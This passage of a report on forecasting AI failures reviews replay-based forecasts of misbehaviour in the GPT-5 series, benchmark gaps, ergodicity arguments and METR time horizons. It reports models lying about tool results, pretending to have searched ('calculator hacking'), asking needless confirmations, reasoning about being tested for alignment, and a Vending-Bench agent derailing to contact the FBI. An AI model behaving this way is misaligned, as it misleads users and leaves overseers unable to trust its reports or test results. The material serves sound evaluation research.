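The probabilities rest on little evidence. Only seven experts answered every question, each exercise took 15 minutes, and the researchers excluded two experts' responses because those experts had misunderstood what they were estimating. Murray and colleagues emphasise how widely the experts disagreed. Giving everyone the same starting figure of 25 per cent may also have kept the estimates closer together. The formula also has a weakness if somebody changes only one factor, because the others may change with it. If malware becomes easier to write, for example, more groups will probably try, and companies will probably spend more on defence.

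*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) extends the approach from a single step to complete scenarios. It first estimates the risk without AI, then adjusts that estimate for AI capabilities, using Cybench and a second benchmark, BountyBench, as indicators. A Bayesian network, a diagram that records how the probability of each event depends on others, combines the separate estimates. Repeated random draws from the network give a range of outcomes, so the total reflects the uncertainty about each step. Panels of human experts and panels of language models both supplied estimates. Agreement among language models is probably weaker evidence than agreement among people, since the models may have learned from much the same text.

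Elicited risk models come closest to meeting Davidson's objection, because they do not require the future to resemble the past. An expert who expects companies to improve their defences next year can lower the probability of access, even if past frequencies don't reflect that change. But the forecast is only as good as the expert's understanding of how attackers and defenders will behave. Davidson's complaint about subjective probabilities still applies to events nobody on the panel has imagined. It is less persuasive for the malware step, because the experts at least know what the task involves and what has made it difficult so far.

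The table lists what each method estimates and what has to be true of the future for the estimate to hold in deployment.

| Method | Quantity estimated | Assumption about the future |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial upper limit | Highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible | Every use has the same chance of failure as a test trial, and uses are independent |
| Bayesian forecast with a flat prior | Chance that the next uses are all clean | Coming uses are exchangeable with the tests |
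| Benchmark accuracy | Performance on the benchmark's own items | None, because it makes no claim about other items |
| Generalized accuracy | Performance on similar items | Users' tasks come from the population that the items represent |
| Scaling by volume | Expected number of failures in a period | The measured rate equals the average rate over all uses in the period |
| Weighting by prevalence | Unrefused harmful requests per query, by category | The mix of requests stays the same, and users' prompts are as hard to refuse as the benchmark's |
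| Importance sampling | Chance of a rare harmful answer to a given query | Users send the tested queries, or others with similar risks |
| Extreme-value extrapolation | Risk from the worst of many queries | Test and deployment queries share one distribution, and the fitted curve holds beyond the data |
| Elicited risk model | Probability or cost of harm in a scenario | The experts have correctly judged how attackers and defenders will behave |

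## Forecasts compared with what happened after release

The direct way to check the table's assumptions about the future is to write down a forecast, release the system and count again. Williams and colleagues did this for models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using ChatGPT conversations from between August 2025 and March 2026. Most of their forecasts were close, but those for the newest model, GPT-5.4, were no more accurate overall than assuming that each misbehaviour would stay as common as it was in the previous model.

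### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In the simulation, the new model answers messages that real users sent to the previous one. For example, if a user asked GPT-5.2 for help with a tax form, GPT-5.4 answers the same request, but the user never sees the answer. A grader, which is another language model with fixed instructions, checks each reply for a given misbehaviour. The forecast is the share of replies that contain it. After release, the same grader measures that share in the new model's replies to real users.

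The grader looked for 20 behaviours. Eleven involve forbidden content, such as harassment, extremist propaganda or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts, lying about what a tool returned, or "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations, 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They excluded traffic from OpenAI's large business customers, from other companies' software that runs on its models, and from its coding agent Codex, as well as every conversation with a file attachment. The agent in the running example, which handles customer records and invoices, would do most of its work in these excluded kinds of traffic.

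The same grader produces both the forecast and the outcome, so comparing the two cannot reveal the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses about half of all harassment both before and after release, the forecast will look accurate. The counts also measure only how often a system fails, not how much harm the failures do.

### Close forecasts and a simple rival

The comparison covered 60 pairs of forecasts and outcomes, 20 each for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the measured rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would therefore be about 7 or 15 per 100,000.

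The correlation is less impressive than it looks. Invented facts appear in hundreds of replies per 100,000 and extremist content in fewer than five, and any sensible forecast will put them in that order. Williams and colleagues list all 20 rates for GPT-5.4. On those figures, the forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the outcomes, but the rates measured for GPT-5.2 have one of about 0.87. The median error is also about 1.5 for both. Six of the behaviours show how the two methods differ, in cases per 100,000 replies:

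| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would become three times as common, which nobody could have predicted from GPT-5.2's rate. It also predicted that the model would invent facts less than half as often as GPT-5.2, but the model invented them somewhat more often.

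Before looking at the outcomes, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that simulation would forecast better than the previous model's rates. They scored each method by how improbable it made the observed counts. Simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to simulation would occur 66 per cent of the time (*p* = 0.66). Nearly all the difference in score comes from three behaviours. Simulation gained about as much on lying about tools as it lost on invented facts, and lost heavily on calculator hacking. A test that depends so much on three behaviours could easily miss a modest advantage, so the result does not show that the methods are equally good.

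The previous rate is hard to beat when little changes. Simulation was closer for only three of the nine behaviours whose rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5, but for eight of the 11 that changed more. Simulation therefore seems the better choice for behaviours that are about to change, but a developer doesn't know before release which ones those are. A big gap between the simulated rate and the previous rate is not a reliable guide, because the rates of invented facts and calculator hacking moved in the opposite direction from the one simulation predicted.

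### More common or less common

Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Assuming no change can't predict a direction, so Williams and colleagues compared simulation with Challenging Prompts, an evaluation that OpenAI already used. It consists of real users' prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and it covers nine of the kinds of forbidden content. Over three releases, the real rate of one of these kinds changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92 per cent) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54 per cent).

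Three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts were ties, which counted as wrong. All three concerned extremist content, which neither the old model nor the new one produced in response to the test prompts. Simulation was right in nine of the other ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven, a much smaller lead. In the 14 cases where the real rate changed less, simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times, so neither did much better than chance.

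The ties are still a real weakness of the older evaluation, because the score can stay at zero failures while the failure rate in ordinary use rises. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, extremist content rose from about 0.1 to 2 cases per 100,000 real replies, although the size of the increase is uncertain because there were so few cases. Both models had zero failures on the test prompts, which were selected for their difficulty.

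The strength of this evidence also depends on when the researchers made the forecasts. Those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The April forecasts of the rates were clearly better than those based on Challenging Prompts (*p* = 0.006). But after seeing the outcomes, the team found an error in their calculation of the rival forecasts, and correcting it weakened the result to *p* = 0.047. They also found that they had copied GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the previous model's rates seem less predictive than they were.

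Williams and colleagues say the corrected comparison with Challenging Prompts should not count as confirmatory. Only the March forecasts existed before release, and they did not significantly outperform Challenging Prompts (*p* = 0.13) or the previous rates (*p* = 0.64).

### Where the largest errors came from

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted. At a million replies a day, a developer would have expected 17 cases a day and seen about 350. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own deployment as well as those from GPT-5.2's. Let *F* be the forecast, *S* the rate when GPT-5.4 replays conversations from its own deployment, and *P* the rate in its real replies. Then

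*F*/*P* = (*F*/*S*) × (*S*/*P*).

The ratio *F*/*S* isolates changes in the conversations, because it compares old conversations with new ones using the same model and test environment. To isolate the difference between the test environment and the actual service, the ratio *S*/*P* compares replayed replies with real ones from the same deployment.

With a perfect test environment, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore have contributed a factor of at least eight to the error in the calculator-hacking forecast. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was running the model through different software from the one that serves ChatGPT, a difference they have since corrected. It is harder to correct for tools such as web search, which depend on things outside the conversation that may have changed by the time of the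 replay.

In this breakdown, the 21-fold error comes mostly from unrepresentative data, whereas Davidson's objection leads one to expect forecasts from past data to fail because the future differs from the past. The conversations behind the GPT-5.4 forecast were six to fifteen weeks older than those behind the outcome. In that time, new topics, new users and people's adjustment to a new model never shifted a rate by more than a factor of about 2.5. The error would have been large even if users had kept asking exactly the same things.

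A faithful test environment is much harder to build for an agent. If an unreleased agent replays old tasks with live tools, it may delete real files, causing the kind of harm the test should forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, using another model to pick out the real run from each pair of real and simulated runs. At first, it chose the simulated run 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, about the same as guessing, once the simulator could consult the original run, the code as it had stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only versions of network services.

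When GPT-5.4 replayed its own Codex tasks in this environment, it misbehaved at rates close to those in the real runs. This is evidence that the environment is realistic, but it does not test a forecast for a new model.

### A few months of persistence

Rates also changed while a single model was in service. For the median behaviour, they varied more within a deployment than between successive deployments, and only the largest changes came with a new model. OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions, so users may not have caused all of this variation. A forecast that is right one week may be wrong a month later, even if no new model is released. Williams and colleagues suggest basing forecasts on only the most recent conversations, though their own forecasts used a much longer period.

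The outcomes for GPT-5.4 cover the seventh to the twenty-first day after release, so the forecast only had to hold for two weeks. All four deployments together span less than eight months. If abrupt changes in use happened once every two years on average, a period of that length would have nearly a three-in-four chance of containing none.

The study is good evidence that rates persist for some weeks between similar models, but it is not evidence of ergodicity, because a mixed coin or a well-filled Pólya urn would pass the same check and neither is ergodic. Davidson granted that some processes look ergodic for short periods, so he could accept all of the study's results. The results are harder to reconcile with the stronger claim that a developer can learn nothing from past traffic, since even carrying over the last rate usually gave a forecast that was right to within a factor of two.

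The researchers exclude sudden jumps in what models can do and accept that replays miss rare failures. OpenAI puts the lowest failure rate these experiments can detect at about one in 200,000 messages. At a million messages a day, a failure at that rate would happen about five times a day.

The method partly answers Davidson's complaint that a list of possible outcomes may be incomplete. Besides counting known behaviours, it uses an automated audit to search the replayed conversations for new ones. Run on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, the audit would have found calculator hacking before release, the only new form of misalignment the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. This is only one success, judged in hindsight, and the behaviour was fairly common. The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real conversations. The team calculates that this rules out new types of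 misalignment occurring in more than about 3 per 100,000 replies, assuming the audit never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample.

### Can the model tell that it is a replay?

When asked, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 per cent of the replayed conversations as tests, about the same share as for real conversations and far less than for conventional tests. Its labels depended largely on format, such as an exam-style question or a request to write the answer to a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mislabelled as tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

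A model that can spot a test when asked may not be thinking about tests while it works, so Williams and colleagues also had monitors read the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before answering. The model reasoned about being overseen or graded in 0.12 per cent of real conversations, but in 62 to 76 per cent of samples from two groups of tests designed to expose scheming or cheating. It explicitly called the situation a test of its alignment in 0.018 per cent of real conversations and in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of those test samples. On all of these measures, the rates in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. In a forum discussion of the study, one commenter wrote that tool errors and unexpected changes to a file make models mention being tested, in real use as well as in replays.

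These results remove one reason to distrust replays, but a model can behave differently in a replay even if it doesn't recognise it as one. The environment made the forecast for calculator hacking wrong by a factor of 21, although replays of this kind look much like ordinary traffic to a model.

### Older conversations and other companies' models

Outsiders cannot replay a company's private conversations, so the OpenAI researchers also tested the method on WildChat, a public set of conversations. Its creators collected them between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to older ChatGPT models to people who agreed to publication. Forecasts from 100,000 of these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. In 63.9 per cent of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified which would misbehave less.

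Conversations two to three years old, which began with much weaker models, produced an average error only about 40 per cent larger than recent ones did. This suggests, roughly, that past traffic becomes less useful for forecasting only slowly. Some of the extra error may have nothing to do with age, because the older conversations came from people who volunteered to have them published, and those people may ask for different things.

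The forecasts were much less accurate for agents' work than the average suggests. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between the WildChat forecasts and the real rates. The error was below a factor of about 11 for 95 per cent of the forecasts. But for six behaviours connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, they report errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. They also report an average error of 3.6 for all the dishonest behaviours together, so the two figures must use different kinds of average, and a few enormous errors may dominate the larger one. Larger errors for agents' work are not surprising, because about two thirds of the WildChat conversations in their sample contain no more than two user messages,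 while an agent may call hundreds of tools in a single task.

Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations with 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating test conversations about high-stakes misbehaviour. The replays and Petri ranked these models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.97), but this agreement does not show that either test predicts behaviour in deployment. The researchers could not check the rankings against outcomes, as they had for OpenAI's models, because they had no record of what the other companies' models did in real use.

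In both studies, one company checked forecasts about its own models with its own grader. A convincing replication would have another developer publish forecasts before a release, measure outcomes over several months, and report failures as fully as Williams and colleagues did. They have asked other laboratories to find out how well public conversations predict the behaviour of the laboratories' own models.

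### The evaluation gap

A test can mislead even if nothing changes between the test and the release. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict a system's real-world usefulness or risk. One cause is contamination. If a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data, the model may answer them from memory and score well without the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Most developers neither track nor disclose contamination.

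Tests also leave out parts of the job. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, an AI agent wrote code that worked, but people had to do considerable work on documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. In another, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on complex tasks with AI help, although they believed it was making them more productive. Performance also varies by culture. Models answered 79 per cent of questions about everyday American culture correctly, but only 12 per cent of questions about Ethiopian culture, so a score from mainly American questions would be wrong for Ethiopian users from the first day of use.

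A study in biology measured the gap unusually directly. Leading models outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, planning and troubleshooting, which has raised the concern that they could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and gave the other 77 access to both the internet and the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They chose these models for their biology benchmark scores, and the models ran without safety classifiers.

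Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the three central tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.76). When planning the trial, the researchers had assumed success rates of 40.4 per cent with AI and 18.8 per cent without. Experts in the field and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, had expected 27.0 per cent with AI (about 21 people instead of four) and 12.0 per cent without. These figures show what well-informed people expected from models with such benchmark scores, though nobody had calculated them from the scores by a formula.

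The trial is stronger evidence against the predicted success rate with AI than against the predicted benefit of AI. The forecasters thought that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely. Because there were only nine successes, the 95 per cent range for the observed ratio is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, and includes their figure. The researchers later pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a doubling is still possible.

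Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for why their results differed from the benchmarks. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. The models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the central tasks, and people who used them obtained the right materials no more often than the others did. Participants may also not have used the models well. Forty per cent of those with access never uploaded a picture, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But people who used the models more did not do better on the one task where the researchers could check this, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap with the benchmarks.

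The trial used current models, so outdated data cannot explain the result. A benchmark measures how well a model answers questions, but this risk depends on what a beginner can do in a laboratory with the model's help. The benchmarks suggested a greater danger than the trial did, while OpenAI's test prompts for extremist content did not detect a rise in real use. Because the errors can go in either direction, a developer cannot correct for them by applying a standard discount to every score.

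Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do, because the models and people's skill in using them are improving. Applying the ratio of 1.4 to a model released a year later assumes that the ratio has stayed the same, which the trial did not test.

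## Why many short tests may misdescribe one long deployment

OpenAI's study counted misbehaviour per reply, and most benchmarks count it per task. Each test trial starts afresh, so a mistake in one cannot affect the next. A deployed agent that keeps a company's accounts builds on its earlier work. If it files an invoice under the wrong supplier in March, it may pay the wrong firm in April and alter the books to match in May. The share of failures in separate trials can therefore be a poor guide to a year of connected work, even if the test tasks are typical and the outside world never changes.

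### The average player and the typical player

The physicist Ole Peters (2019), in *The ergodicity problem in economics*, discusses a gamble that shows how far the two can diverge. A player starts with $100 and stakes everything on each toss of a fair coin. Heads multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The expected factor per round is

0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.05,

so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a single player who keeps going will see about as many tails as heads, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round, so the typical player loses about 5 per cent a round.

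After two rounds, a quarter of the players have $225, half have $90 and a quarter have $36. The average is $110.25, although three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds, the average is about $13,000 and the median is 52 cents. Only 14 per cent of players are ahead, and a very few of them hold nearly all the money.

Peters calls wealth in this gamble nonergodic because the ensemble average does not show what happens to one player over time. Davidson used the same word for a different problem. The coin in Peters's gamble never changes, so anyone who has watched a thousand tosses can calculate a player's prospects quite accurately. Davidson was concerned with cases where no record of past tosses would reveal the chances of the next one. John Kay, in *Ergodicity*, distinguishes "small worlds", where the problem is completely specified, from "large worlds", where people cannot list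 all the outcomes or the underlying process is not stationary. Kay mentions neither man, but Peters's gamble belongs to a small world and Davidson's economy to a large one. Even in a small world, a forecaster who has the right frequency can misjudge one player's prospects by using the ensemble average.

### The economists' reply

Peters used such examples to argue against expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk. The theory gives each sum of money *x*ⱼ a subjective value *U*(*x*ⱼ) and recommends the option with the highest total of *p*ⱼ*U*(*x*ⱼ), where *p*ⱼ is the probability of that sum. Peters objected that nobody receives an average over parallel lives, and criticized the theory for "an indiscriminate assumption of ergodicity". He proposed judging an option by how fast wealth grows along one path.

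Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, answer that the weighted total is only a way of ranking options. It applies to one person making one choice, and nobody has to receive the average, so the theory requires no assumptions about processes over time. They also give a counterexample to Peters's criterion, in which a person with $10,000 chooses between two three-round processes. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 every round and leaves a thousandth of a cent. Process B has a one in 10,000 chance each round of dividing wealth by 10 to the power of 200,000, and otherwise multiplies it by ten. Almost anyone would choose B, which has a more than 99.9 per cent chance of leaving $10 million, but Peters's criterion favours A because its average growth rate is higher.

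The counterexample works because the disaster is unlikely to happen in only three rounds. Over 10,000 rounds of B, the chance of it happening rises to 63 per cent. Doctor and colleagues note that they can construct a similar example for any finite number of rounds, so anyone using the growth rate must still state how long the player intends to continue.

The economist Roger Farmer, in *The Peters Paradox*, objects to the vocabulary. He attributes the gap between the two averages to Jensen's inequality, which implies that the expected logarithm of wealth never exceeds the logarithm of expected wealth. A person whose utility is the logarithm of wealth would not keep staking everything, so the standard theory already gives sensible advice. Farmer also recalls that John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, solved the gambler's problem in 1956 by staking a fixed fraction of wealth each time. For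 this coin, the best fraction is a quarter. One head and one tail then multiply wealth by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125, so the typical player gains about 0.6 per cent a round instead of losing about 5 per cent.

Peters's side can accept all of that arithmetic. *This 'fix' for economic theory changes everything from gambles to Ponzi schemes* (2019) quotes a defence by Andrea Taroni in *Nature Physics*. Taroni concedes that it may sound obvious that wealth over time matters more than an average over parallel states, but maintains that economic models keep getting this wrong. Peters also claims to explain caution where economists merely assume it. He argues that people who want their wealth to grow should be more careful when bets multiply wealth than when they add to it, and cites a Danish experiment in which people behaved that way. Doctor and colleagues reply that multiplied bets are harder to judge,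 which makes people cautious anyway, and that the experimenters carried out only ten of each participant's 312 choices.

Farmer, and Doctor and colleagues, seem right that economists had not overlooked the difference. But nobody in the dispute questions the two growth rates, which matters more to a forecaster. The coin comes up tails half the time whether the player stakes all of their money or a quarter of it, so the frequency of losses does not determine the outcome without a rule for how losses combine. Similarly, two developers may rely on the same benchmark frequency but run very different risks if one lets an agent spend a quarter of a budget and the other lets it spend the whole budget.

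### States with no way back

Peters's player can always recover in principle, because a long run of heads would restore the lost money. An absorbing state allows no recovery. A bankrupt firm may be in one, and so may a hospital that has lost its only copy of a patient's records. Suppose a system has a 1 per cent chance of irreversible failure in every week that it is still intact. Its chance of surviving a year is

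0.99⁵² ≈ 0.59,

and its chance of surviving ten years is about 0.5 per cent. Ninety-nine in a hundred one-week tests on fresh systems would end well, yet on almost every path the long-run share of weeks in working order is zero.

The process is nonergodic because the probability of finding the system intact falls every week. It can still be fully calculated from frequencies, so it is another exception to Davidson's third statement. If a tester runs 1,000 one-week trials and sees ten irreversible failures, 59 per cent is a reasonable forecast of the chance of surviving a year. But the sampling error grows with the period. Ten failures in 1,000 trials are compatible with a weekly failure chance of about 0.5 to 1.8 per cent, which corresponds to a chance of surviving the year of 78 to 38 per cent.

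All this assumes that the weekly chance of failure stays at 1 per cent for as long as the system is intact. Suppose instead that it starts at 1 per cent and rises by a tenth of a percentage point each week, because small uncorrected errors accumulate in the agent's files. The chance of surviving the year drops to 15 per cent. One-week trials on fresh systems would still give a failure rate of 1 per cent, however many the tester ran, because no trial lasts long enough for the errors to accumulate.

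A mixture of systems has the opposite effect. If half the systems never fail and the other half have a 2 per cent weekly chance of failing, the average in the first week is again 1 per cent, but 67 per cent of the systems survive the year. By then the survivors fail at a rate of about 0.5 per cent a week. The rate falls because dangerous systems have dropped out, but an observer might conclude that individual systems become safer with age. The best data on how AI agents fail in long tasks are ambiguous in the same way.

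### An agent's half-life

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed experts on mostly software tasks and defined a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task that the model completes half the time. The 80 per cent horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

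The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. If *T* is the 50 per cent horizon, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

*S*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t*/*T*).

If a task is a series of steps with the same chance of failure at each, and failing any step fails the whole task, then doubling the task's length squares the chance of success. An agent that completes half of all one-day tasks should therefore complete a quarter of two-day tasks. Under this model, the 80 per cent horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time, is 0.32 of the 50 per cent horizon, and the 99 per cent horizon is about a seventieth of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data when Ord wrote, had a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80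 per cent horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted ratio, given the noise.

Claude Opus 4.5 fitted Ord's formula much less well. On METR's original set of tasks, it had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The formula predicts an 80 per cent horizon of 93 minutes. Some of the gap may be noise, because METR's 95 per cent interval for the 50 per cent horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, as quoted in the forum thread *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*. At the bottom of that range, the formula would predict an 80 per cent horizon of 35 minutes.

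Differences between tasks could also produce the gap, even if the agent's chance of failing never changes during a task. Suppose the agent almost never fails on half of the tasks and has a half-life of 37 minutes on the rest. It would then complete 80 per cent of 27-minute tasks and just over 50 per cent of tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes, as METR measured. Ord had warned in a footnote that a mixture of easier and harder tasks could look like a falling failure rate.

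METR's repeated runs show that tasks do differ in this way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third, and gives mixed results on the rest. Its 50 per cent horizon, 2 hours 17 minutes, falls within that range. If every task of a given length were equally hard for GPT-5, six runs of the same task would all succeed or all fail less than 7 per cent of the time. For most of these tasks, then, the 50 per cent figure is an average over the collection, like the ensemble average for the bag of coins, and not the agent's chance of success on any one task.

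### Two short runs against one long one

Early in 2026, Ord changed his mind and accepted, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard model of survival in which the failure rate is constant if a number *k* is 1, falls if *k* is smaller and rises if *k* is larger. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were clearly below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Ord remained puzzled by Opus 4.5, whose 80 per cent horizon should have been about 44 minutes with *k* at 0.6.

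Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's fitted curve cannot support the conclusion Ord drew from it. Whenever the curve's 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of its 50 per cent horizon or less, a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can reproduce the curve exactly, and so can a mixture in which every task's failure rate rises as the task goes on. For Opus 4.5 the ratio is 0.09, so its curve is compatible with falling, constant or rising failure rates.

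Running the same task more than once provides the missing information. If a task has a constant failure rate λ, the chance that two separate runs of length *t* both succeed is

e^(−λ*t*) × e^(−λ*t*) = e^(−λ2*t*),

which is the chance that one run of length 2*t* succeeds. Two fresh one-hour runs are then exactly as risky as one two-hour run. If the rate rises during a task, the two short runs are safer. If it falls, they are more dangerous. The comparison still works when tasks have different failure rates, provided the mix of difficulty is the same at every length.

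Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no model whose failure rate clearly fell. On the original set of tasks, the results for the five most capable models pointed to a rising rate, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches to prevent a shared technical fault from making them agree. The results were weaker on the newer set of tasks, where the same comparison pointed to a rising rate for three of the five models it could cover. A further analysis, which used all pairs of runs but only tasks with measured human times, pointed to a rising rate for none of ten models.

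Even the stronger result could arise because longer tasks are harder per minute from the start. METR never observes one task at two lengths, so Zhao has to assume that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued for another hour. Zhao also states that AI assistants did much of the mathematics, coding and drafting of the paper, which has not yet had independent review. The mathematical point about the curve is easy to check and rests on older results in survival analysis, but the estimates of rising rates are tentative.

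METR's data do not establish whether the chance of failure per minute stays constant, rises or falls. The uncertainty is greatest for high reliability. Ord notes that the Weibull curve puts the 99 per cent horizon at a twentieth of what METR's own curve gives, and that the data do not favour either curve.

### How far the horizons reach

METR stresses that a time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work unattended. METR also would not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because the problems are separate. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem.

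Most of these tasks let an agent recover from mistakes. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's admission that very few of them are "punishing". An agent that deletes the wrong file in a test environment can often restore it and still pass, so a high success rate may partly reflect this ability to recover, which would not help after an irreversible payment.

The newest models also exceed the range that the tests can measure reliably. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. For its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found models weaker where the work requires judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*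 (2026). When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

Work inside AI companies suggests that real tasks are harder still. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam interprets figures from Google and OpenAI as 80 per cent horizons of about 9 and 16 minutes, whereas extrapolations from METR's chart suggest six hours or more. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure himself, and researchers who know their own code finish tasks faster than METR's contractors do, so the same work is measured as a shorter task. These differences probably explain part of the gap, which Naam puts at more than thirtyfold.

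### Runs that derail

A long simulation is closer to a deployment than a collection of separate tasks is. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs had language models run a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Every step was easy, but a run could last months of simulated time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a healthy profit on average. Yet every model had runs that went wrong, often after a small mistake such as assuming a delivery had arrived when it had not. The model then acted on the false belief, misread the results, and rarely recovered. In one run, Claude decided the business had closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI.

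These failures did not coincide with the model's working memory filling up, so a longer memory alone would probably not have prevented them. Later models did much better in Vending-Bench 2, a test lasting one simulated year that Andon Labs released in November 2025. However, a few very profitable runs can raise the average final balance enough to hide the runs that collapsed, just as average wealth can mislead in Peters's gamble.

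Conversations can go wrong in a similar way. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues gave models the same instructions either all at once or in pieces over several messages. Average performance was 39 per cent lower when the instructions came in pieces, mainly because results varied more from run to run. Models often guessed too early and then built on the guess. Safeguards can weaken too. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that a model might correctly refer a suicidal user to a helpline at first, but after many messages give an answer that breaks its safety rules.

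The replay method of Williams and colleagues only partly captures how a model's early replies affect its later ones, because the earlier replies in each conversation came from the previous model. If the new model tends to make an early mistake and then build on it, a replay that asks for only the next reply will miss most of the consequences.

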